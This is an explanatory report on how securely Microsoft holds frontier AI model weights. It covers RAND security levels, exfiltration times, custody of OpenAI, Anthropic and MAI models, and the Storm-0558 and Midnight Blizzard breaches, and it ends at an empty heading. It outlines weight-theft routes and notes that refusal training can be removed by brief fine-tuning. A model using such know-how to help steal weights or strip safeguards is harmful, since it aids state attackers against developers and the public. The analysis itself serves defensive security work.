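# Microsoft as a custodian of frontier AI model weights, and what its security record implies

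## What are model weights, and what does it take to guard them?

Microsoft, an American software and cloud computing company, stores and runs frontier models in its data centres. These are artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time, and they include both Microsoft's own and those of other developers such as OpenAI. Hackers working for the Chinese and Russian governments broke into Microsoft's systems in attacks that came to light in 2023 and 2024, and the company responded with a large security reform, the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft's ability to keep frontier models from a determined state depends on those defences, on what there is to steal, and on how a thief would get it out.

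Someone who steals an AI model mainly steals a very large file of numbers. A current AI model is a network of simple calculations, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that set how strongly each calculation affects the next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, on thousands of chips over weeks or months, until the model performs well. The weights then hold most of what the training budget bought. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, supplies much of this field's vocabulary. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old.

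To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (how its calculations connect), and neither has to come from the developer. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A large model does not fit on a single chip, so a lone hacker would have to rent hardware, but a state could easily find it. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

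Stolen weights come without most of the developer's safeguards. When someone uses a model through the developer's website, the developer filters questions and answers, monitors for misuse, and can close the user's account. These safeguards run on servers around the model and are not part of the weights. The weights do retain the effects of training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

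Unlike a stolen password, which a company can change, stolen weights keep working in every copy, so the owner cannot undo the loss. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The count is based on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

AI companies have secrets besides model weights, especially the techniques that make training efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while an owner can gather weights on a few secured servers. That makes weights easier to guard, but it also means their security depends heavily on whoever runs the servers. A company whose systems store or run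 a model's weights is their custodian, whether or not it owns the model.

### Weights in storage, in transit and in use

Most copies of a model's weights are stored as files on disks at some point. Encryption protects them well there, because someone who steals the disk without the key can't read them. It also works when the weights travel over a network, for instance from the training site to the sites that serve the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting weights in both situations and storing them on secure servers rather than local devices.

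To run the model, a chip needs the weights unencrypted, because it multiplies their actual values to produce each token. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for models of this size. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the chip's computing cores and memory as a target for physical attack, since the data there is unencrypted during computation. A popular model's weights are exposed around the clock, in the memory of many chips at many sites. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to the owner which software is running, reduces the exposed area, but the security company Irregular notes that computation inside the protected zone still uses unencrypted weights.

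Encrypting stored weights does not protect them from an attacker who can impersonate an authorised machine or the engineer who administers it. Such machines must be able to obtain the key to load the model, so the attacker gets the weights in readable form without breaking the encryption.

### How long it takes to carry off a terabyte

Size is the only property of weights that favours the defender, because larger files take longer to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take roughly 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a good household line, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. Data centres have far faster links than either, and at 10 gigabits a second the copy would take about 13 minutes.

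Real models can be larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot has released for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the cloud company Rackspace (2026). At one byte each, they would take about 62 hours to transfer at the higher of the two speeds and 259 days at the lower. Thieves can halve these times by compressing the file, rounding each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality.

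This is why there is interest in capping how fast data can leave the place where the weights are. Thiergart and colleagues write for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government. They would enforce the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if intruders have taken over the software undetected. Transfers too large for the cap would have to go out on encrypted physical media.

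A patient intruder could still steal the terabyte of weights under a cap of 1 megabit a second. The copying would take 93 days, and RAND observes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. At a tenth of that speed, it would take two and a half years, by which time the model would be well behind the frontier.

A busy public service could not run under so low a cap. If a million people were receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, the service would send out 1.6 gigabits of legitimate text a second. A single outbound connection with that capacity could carry the whole terabyte in under an hour and a half. The draft standard states that the cap works only where the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them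 an extremely useful tool that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others called them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. These figures suggest that both camps have a case, for different kinds of site. A research cluster with a few hundred users can operate under a tight cap, but a site serving the public would have to split its traffic among many separately capped enclosures or rely on another safeguard.

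### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

A custodian's security can only be judged against a particular kind of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and elsewhere, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has all the abilities of the ones below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, and each level includes every measure from the levels below.

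| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
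| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Central storage on dedicated devices, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

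The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can appear in two of them. A leading state can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Thiergart and colleagues describe the top class as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. "Secure against states" can therefore mean either SL4 or the much more demanding SL5.

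A big cloud provider already supplies some of the SL1 protections, including its data centres, which RAND lists as that level's physical security. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The report says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely" stop its attackers and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to, so a custodian could install everything in the table and still lose the weights to a state.

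In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, holds that purpose-built SL5 sites for running finished models can be built today with proven technology, provided that their operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. An ordinary commercial cloud is not such a site. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to train models and do research at SL5 too, and is working towards 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

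### How a cloud decides who may touch what

Hyperscalers are the few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that rent out computing on a global scale. Each customer organisation has a tenant, a separate account space with its own users and permissions. Tenants share buildings, networks and often machines, and the separation between them is mostly software.

A cloud's control plane is the software and identity systems people use to administer it. An administrator can use it to start a machine, attach a disk, copy that disk, or give someone else permission to do these things. Anyone who controls it can reach the machines and data it manages without breaking into each one.

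When an engineer logs in with a password and a second factor, an identity service issues an identity token, a short block of data that names the engineer and expires after a set time. The service signs the token with a signing key, which is a secret number. Other systems use a matching public number to check the signature and, if it is valid, let the engineer in without requiring the password again.

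This is convenient, but it concentrates risk. A thief who steals one token can act as one person until the token expires, while a thief who steals the signing key can make new tokens for anyone the key covers, without needing a password or second factor, until the owner notices and retires the key. RAND lists the theft of such secrets among the ways to undermine an access control system. Encrypting the stored weights may not help if the service that holds the decryption keys accepts the forged token.

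### How a custodian can lose them

RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights. Eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. For a cloud custodian, the main routes are stolen credentials, software flaws, insiders, physical access and the supply chain. Money spent on closing one does nothing to close the others.

Attackers favour stolen credentials because they make a theft look like an employee's ordinary work. They trick staff into giving up passwords, find keys that someone left exposed, or use a minor account to gain access to more powerful ones. They often get credentials by exploiting software flaws. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. States can also use stockpiled zero-days, which are flaws that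 the software's maker does not yet know about, so prompt updating does not protect against them.

An insider, someone whose job gives them access to the systems, can skip these steps. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, yet SL2 does not cover them. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Attackers can also get physical access through staff, a break-in or a planted device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

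The supply chain includes everyone the custodian depends on. Thiergart and colleagues worry about chips altered during manufacture to give hidden access that bypasses every other defence. The supply chain also includes other custodians, such as Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, intruders misused internal credentials to reach customer accounts, a limited number of which lost "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks attributes that breach to criminals, and *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the group as financially motivated, so the incident falls well short of a state operation. The second breach began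 on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. By the next day the intruders had moved from there to Fireworks's development machines and were running their own programs on them. Fireworks found no effect on the systems that serve models to customers, according to Rackspace, but a customer who had inspected only Fireworks's own defences would have missed the entry point at the cloud provider.

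## Whose models does Microsoft hold, and on what terms?

Microsoft keeps frontier models in its data centres under three kinds of arrangement. It trains and owns some models. It licenses others, chiefly OpenAI's, runs them on its own servers and sells access to them. It also rents computers to AI companies, which use their own staff to run their own models on them. The arrangement determines who administers the model, and therefore whose passwords, employees and mistakes could expose the weights.

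OpenAI's models fall under two of these arrangements, because OpenAI licenses them to Microsoft and also runs its own services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Customers cannot easily tell the arrangements apart. Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service that offers models from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, lists them in one catalogue, and customers pay through their Azure account whoever operates the model.

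### The terms of the OpenAI agreements

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of it, a stake worth about $135 billion at the time. The two companies also signed a new agreement. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. The rights also cover, "with appropriate safety guardrails", models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.

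Microsoft's rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, had a shorter term. They were to last until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. Apart from these models, it excludes model weights, model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data centre hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to everything excluded.

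Microsoft's rights through 2032 therefore cover the weights of models that OpenAI sells. The weights of internal models appear to count as research IP, so under the October terms Microsoft also had rights to them, but for a shorter time. Internal models can be much more capable than the ones a lab sells, which makes them more valuable to a thief.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and OpenAI's products ship there first unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI may now serve all its products from any cloud. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* adds that the amendment removed the AGI clause. The announcement does not mention research IP,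 so it is unclear whether Microsoft's rights to internal models still end in 2030.

OpenAI's weights are likely to spread to more companies while also remaining with Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI has since expanded a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years, according to The Next Web. A thief needs to breach only one of the clouds that run a particular OpenAI model to steal it, so even a perfect defence at Microsoft would not be enough to protect the model. Neither announcement sets a security standard for the weights, though the two companies made a separate security pact in 2026.

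### Does Microsoft have copies of OpenAI's weights?

Public evidence suggests that Microsoft has copies of OpenAI's models as well as a licence to use them. In a joint statement with OpenAI in early 2026, Microsoft described its position as "license and access" to intellectual property across OpenAI's models and products, and "access" suggests more than legal permission. OpenAI could in principle honour a licence without handing over any files, by running the models itself and letting Microsoft's customers send it requests.

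Microsoft's account of its hosting is better evidence. In a security post that uses Foundry's old name, Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft said it hosts its AI platforms, including the Azure OpenAI Service, entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to the companies that made the models. It also said that those companies, "including close partners like OpenAI", have no access to the hosted models.

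Microsoft does not say outright that it holds the weights, but servers that run a model without connecting to OpenAI must have them, so Microsoft has working copies of the OpenAI models it serves this way. The post predates the service's renaming in November 2025, but if the arrangement still holds, those copies include GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable model when Microsoft launched it in Foundry around September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*).

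Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear to have disclosed whether Microsoft receives models before release, or whether it has ever received an internal one. They have not explained publicly whether a Microsoft engineer can open the files, or whether OpenAI delivers them encrypted so that only the serving machines can unlock them. The hosting post doesn't answer these questions, because Microsoft wrote it for customers who feared that a model might attack them. It describes scans for malware, software flaws, backdoors and tampering, which protect those customers but do little to prevent theft of the model.

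More of OpenAI's weights are in Microsoft's data centers because OpenAI runs its own operations on Azure. Microsoft has built a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips for OpenAI, and Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said in the announcement that it would let OpenAI serve "multitrillion-parameter models". At one byte per parameter, each copy of such a model would take up several terabytes. The Stack reports that OpenAI also depends on Azure's managed Kubernetes service to train its models. Kubernetes distributes programs across many machines, and in a managed service the cloud provider runs the servers that coordinate this.

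Whether OpenAI has handed Microsoft copies of its models matters less than it first seems, because models that OpenAI trains on Azure are there from the start, before any licence applies. An intruder with enough control over Azure might reach them even if OpenAI had never given Microsoft a file.

### The models Microsoft trains itself

Microsoft's own models carry the prefix MAI, for Microsoft AI, the division that builds them. It released seven in June 2026, led by a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. The technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), gives the underlying model 962 billion parameters, with about 35 billion active for each token. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up just under a terabyte. Microsoft trained the model on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in a cluster it operates within Azure, and did not use the outputs of other companies' models as training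 data. No other lab has a claim on these weights or a say in how Microsoft guards them.

The June model was good but not at the frontier. Microsoft AI reported scores of 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering tasks, and 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It rated the model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model. The Decoder judged at the time that Microsoft was still catching up on reasoning.

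Microsoft has been trying to close the gap since. In July it began routing some features of its apps to MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, called self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an August interview with Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*. In October Microsoft AI (2026) published an article on frontier pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. MAI-Thinking-1 was still the reasoning model on its list of latest models then.

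Seven further models followed in November. The comparisons in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) are the company's own:

| MAI model | Compared with | Microsoft's result |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of the coding quality at about 40% of the price |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% of the performance at 5% of the price |
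| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal performance at 65% of the price |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Better quality on one cybersecurity benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task |

If these figures are accurate, Microsoft's coding models are close behind strong commercial rivals and much cheaper. The figures don't show that Microsoft has caught up with the best, because Opus 5.5 ranks below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the one comparison with Astra covers a narrow skill. A state that wanted the most capable general model in Microsoft's buildings would still target OpenAI's first. It might also want MAI Cyber 2 Flash, since a model that finds flaws in large codebases is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

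Microsoft also distributes its MAI weights more widely than it would those of a closely held model. Under MAI Licensed Weights, it adapts a model to a customer's needs, and the customer runs the adapted model in its own part of Azure. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) explains that Microsoft does not publish the weights, and *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the licence restricts them to Azure. Lower costs could make such copies common. In Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, the American telephone company AT&T reports that its version of Code 2 Flash beats GPT-6.1 Sol at standard 5G network analysis for a fiftieth of the cost. For now, Microsoft offers the licences only through consulting engagements.

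A clause that confines weights to Azure binds honest customers, but its value against a thief depends on whether the customer's administrators can copy the file. If they can, a thief could get the weights through any licensee's staff or passwords. If Microsoft lets customers use the model without being able to read its weights, each new customer adds far fewer people who could leak them.

Other companies may hold MAI weights too. In its June announcement, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI said it planned to offer its models through Fireworks, Baseten and OpenRouter, and that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves. OpenRouter mainly passes requests to whoever hosts a model, but Fireworks and Baseten run models on servers they manage. Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026, but whether it had MAI weights at the time is not public.

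### Claude, on Azure but run by Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became both a supplier to Microsoft and a large customer in November 2025. It committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing capacity, while Microsoft committed to investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic and added Claude to the Foundry catalogue (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

At first Microsoft sold Claude through Foundry without hosting it, so as of April 2026 the arrangement did not require Microsoft to hold Claude's weights. *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a customer's post on Microsoft's support forum, cited company documents that appeared to show that Anthropic ran the models on infrastructure it managed, while Microsoft handled identity, billing and the interface. Another customer's post, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), contrasted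 this with Amazon's and Google's clouds, where Claude already ran on the provider's own machines.

That changed in June, when Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available on Azure, running on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems. With this option, the chips that run the model are part of Azure (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), so the weights must be in the memory of Microsoft's machines whenever a customer uses it.

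Claude still does not fit Microsoft's description of hosted models as running on Microsoft's servers with no live connection to their makers. The Azure version now runs on Microsoft's servers, but Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* also says that operational data, such as safety filter scores and usage records, goes to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Customers can also choose a version that Anthropic hosts, which does not run on Microsoft's servers and does have a live connection to Anthropic.

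Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are available on Azure, where Foundry places them by default. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are available only in the version that Anthropic hosts. This split may be a security decision, or it may reflect where Anthropic has enough chips. It reduces what a thief could take from the Azure service, but perhaps not from Azure as a whole, because "Anthropic infrastructure" can include computers that Anthropic rents, and Anthropic has agreed to rent $30 billion worth from Microsoft. Anthropic does not specify whose data centres run its strongest models for Foundry customers.

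Foundry also carries models from other developers. Some, such as DeepSeek's R1, have open weights, so theft from Microsoft is not a concern because anyone can download them. Microsoft's general statement about hosting models on its own servers would mean that it also holds the weights of the closed models, but Claude shows that a listing in the catalogue does not prove this. Microsoft does not appear to have published how custody works for each lab.

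### Who can log in, who holds the keys and who answers for security

Published documents make it fairly clear who operates each model. They reveal much less about encryption keys and about responsibility for a theft.

| | MAI models | OpenAI models that Microsoft serves | Models that OpenAI and Anthropic run on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the model | Microsoft, and possibly customers and outside hosts for the copies they run | Microsoft; OpenAI has no access to the hosted copy | The lab, on machines and control software that Microsoft provides |
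| Who holds the keys to the stored weights | Presumably Microsoft; not public | Not public | Not public |
| Who answers for security | Microsoft | Microsoft towards customers; its duties to OpenAI are not public | The lab for its own service, Microsoft for the cloud beneath; the exact division is not public |

The missing information about keys matters most for the models that labs run on rented machines. If Anthropic alone controlled the key to its stored weights, a Microsoft administrator who copied a disk would get an unreadable file. If Microsoft managed the key, the administrator could read the copy if they could also get the key service to release the key. Anthropic's guide for Foundry customers covers how to log in and where prompts are processed, but not the keys to the weights.

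It is also unclear who would be responsible if Claude's weights were stolen from Azure. Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor and as the provider of the service-level agreement for Claude on Azure, but neither role settles this. The first concerns customers' prompts and answers, and the second concerns matters such as the service's reliability. Microsoft's staff do not operate Claude, but some of them administer the cloud it runs on, and it is disputed whether this makes them insiders under Anthropic's own security commitments.

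OpenAI cannot reach the copies of its models that Microsoft hosts, so it probably could not watch them for intruders or shut them down by itself. It has to rely on Microsoft to notice a theft and report it.

### Capacity rented from smaller cloud companies

Maginative's *Microsoft Deploys World's First Production GB300 Supercluster for OpenAI* reports that Microsoft has been securing computing capacity through "neoclouds" in addition to its own data centres. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. A lab that puts its weights on Azure could therefore be depending on a company with which it has no contract.

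How much this adds to the risk depends on what Microsoft rents. If it leases a building and installs its own machines, the landlord's staff may be able to get near the hardware but have no reason to hold passwords for it. If it rents working machines, the provider may also maintain their basic software and network and carry out repairs. The provider is then also a custodian, and the safety of the weights depends on its defences. The second Fireworks breach began at an outside provider of this sort.

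Microsoft's descriptions of its hosting do not make clear which case applies. A cluster that Microsoft operates, like the one that trained MAI-Thinking-1, could be in a building that someone else owns. The phrase "its own servers" is more definite, but it comes from a post that predates Claude's move onto Azure and the MAI releases of 2026. Microsoft does not appear to have disclosed what share of its frontier models runs on rented machines, or whether it keeps the most valuable weights off them.

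## What did two state breaches reveal about how Microsoft guards secrets?

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and enter mailboxes that Microsoft hosts for American officials. Late that year Russian intelligence used an old account and excessive software permissions to break into the mail of Microsoft's own executives. No public evidence shows that either group reached model weights, but the breaches still matter for weights because Microsoft also uses keys, accounts and permissions to control access to models.

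The fullest public account of the Chinese breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board brought together US officials and private security experts to investigate major cyber incidents. For this review, it consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

The Chinese group, which Microsoft first called Storm-0558 and now calls Antique Typhoon, specialises in login systems. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. According to the Board, the Aurora hackers looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their cryptographic keys. A state that wanted to steal model weights from a cloud would need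 people with these skills.

The key that Storm-0558 used dated from 2016. Microsoft had created it to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after a major cloud outage linked to the procedure. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, and in 2023 its systems still accepted tokens signed with the 2016 key.

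If the key had protected model weights, its age would have mattered even more, because a thief who took such a key in 2021 and used it in 2023 could have reached models that did not exist at the time of the theft. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for instance every month, which would leave a thief only weeks to use one.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a consumer key could open business accounts when it should not have. In 2018, the company began publishing a single list of the public keys that other systems use to check both consumer and business signatures. It gave developers software that checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was valid for that kind of account. The mail system's developers switched to the shared list in 2022 and assumed that the software made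 both checks. Business mail then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key, so Storm-0558 could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

If a service that releases decryption keys for weights had the same flaw, an attacker could use a forged token to unlock the weights. The Board found that Storm-0558 could also have used its key on other Microsoft cloud applications. It did not specify whether these included the tools for administering Azure, which would matter most for weights.

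The earliest known access was on 15 May 2023, but the group may have got in earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The group used scripts to retrieve messages, attachments and lists of folders through the web version of Outlook (Microsoft, 2023). It got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

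Microsoft believes Storm-0558 kept its list of targets short to avoid discovery. A thief who wanted one model might need to misuse only a single account, but would have to move far more data.

### A theft that Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft has never publicly established how Storm-0558 got the key, but it suspects a link to an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company, and it believes the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network without detecting the compromise. The group captured a login token and used it to pose as the engineer on that network between April and August 2021.

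While inside, the group looked for documents about identity systems and how Azure is managed. Someone trying to steal model weights would want the same documents, to learn which accounts and machines lead to the models. The way in had nothing to do with AI, so a lab that inspected only the systems running its model would have missed it.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation for the theft of the key. It said that a system that signed tokens had crashed in April 2021, and that the automatic snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, had wrongly included the key. Staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to the corporate network for debugging, where the engineer's compromised account had access to it. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs showing the theft.

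Microsoft had not found any crash dump that contained the key. Its staff realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and told the Board in November. Microsoft corrected the post publicly only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It had argued that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and closed the hole could not judge their risk. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that staff errors let the key out of the secure environment and the group found it through the engineer's account.

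When the Board finished its review, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key as it was created and that the attacker had a quantum computer. Nobody had determined whether the group had taken other keys. Microsoft limited that danger by revoking all consumer signing keys valid at the time and issuing new ones from better protected systems.

Microsoft could not have revoked a stolen model, and the lab that owned it might not have learned whether attackers could still get in the same way. The lab would need to know that before deciding whether to put its next model on the same cloud.

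### The customer that noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the breach. It saw the first signs on 15 June 2023 and called Microsoft the next day. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when mailboxes were opened in an unusual way. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, and the Board heard that few of the other victims, if any, had bought one.

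Microsoft's investigators first assumed that Storm-0558 was stealing genuine tokens from customers' devices. They realised only on 26 June that the group was forging tokens with one of Microsoft's own keys, and they finished blocking the group in early July. By then it had been able to read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Victims without the premium licence could not reconstruct what it had read, because Microsoft could not supply detailed logs for the period before it turned on detailed logging for them.

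The State Department noticed the breach of its mail, but there may be no customer who could notice a theft of weights in the same way, since OpenAI cannot watch the copies of its models that Microsoft hosts. Anthropic is better placed, but it may not see everything that happens in the cloud beneath its service. A custodian's own ability to spot an intruder therefore matters more for weights than it did for mail.

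### Midnight Blizzard and the forgotten test account

The US and British governments identify the Russian hackers, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 they began trying common passwords on a small number of Microsoft accounts. Microsoft said they made few attempts on each account and sent them through home internet connections to look like ordinary users. They guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, which did not require a second factor.

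RAND lists multifactor login among the measures for SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. The comparison is a little harsh, since the tenant held nothing valuable itself and Microsoft's current rules would require multifactor login for a new tenant. But the tenant contained an old test application with high permissions in Microsoft's corporate environment.

Such an application can act in other systems without anyone logging in each time. The hackers took over the old application and used it to give new applications they had created access to mailboxes across the company. They copied messages and attachments from senior leaders and from staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments, among others. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

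AI development also involves test accounts and temporary tools. For example, a tool that measures a model's performance may need permission to load the weights. If the tool keeps that permission after the project ends, someone who guesses the password of a neglected account could use the tool to reach the model, even if Microsoft protects the main service well.

This time Microsoft's own security team found the intruders, on 12 January 2024, by examining logs of how applications had used the mail system. Microsoft said in an investor filing that it removed their access to the mail accounts on or about the following day. They had been inside for six or seven weeks, about as long as Storm-0558.

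The stolen mail contained passwords and other secrets, which let the hackers continue the intrusion. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that they had used these secrets to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems, and had increased some attacks, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold in February. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that the company was still trying to evict the hackers eight weeks after discovering them.

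In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2024), told Congress that SVR hackers used to withdraw when a victim discovered them, but now commit more resources and fight for control of the computer. Microsoft still warned in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that the attacker could use the stolen information in further attempts. A custodian of weights therefore can't assume that a state attacker will stop once discovered.

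Some of the secrets in the stolen email belonged to customers, who had sent them to Microsoft. CISA's *Mitigating the Significant Risk From Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft Corporate Email System* (2024), an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had also taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft. AI labs that rent Microsoft's computers presumably write to its engineers too, but it is not public whether the stolen messages contained any of their secrets.

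Source code for Microsoft's cloud might reveal flaws that a thief could use to get past the systems guarding model weights, and code for training models would itself be worth stealing. Microsoft has not disclosed which repositories the hackers opened.

### Did either group reach model weights?

The public record contains no sign that either group stole AI models. Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner during both breaches, so there were probably valuable models to steal. In the Chinese case, Microsoft found that after getting in, the group only read and copied its targets' mail.

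In the Russian case, Microsoft (2024) wrote in January that it had no evidence of access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". By March it could no longer say this about source code. The January statement may have been correct, since the hackers could have used the stolen secrets later, but such an assurance can quickly go out of date.

The March update did not mention AI systems. Microsoft wrote only that it had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts had been compromised. A model that answers customers' questions might fall under that description, but one still in training would not.

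This omission is weak evidence either way, because the update was short and neither group is known to have been looking for AI models. Storm-0558 wanted diplomatic mail, and Midnight Blizzard was initially after information about itself. More likely than not, both left the weights alone. But Microsoft's failure to find evidence to the contrary is less reassuring than it might be, because the company certainly lost the signing key and also failed to find evidence of how that happened.

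### What the Review Board concluded

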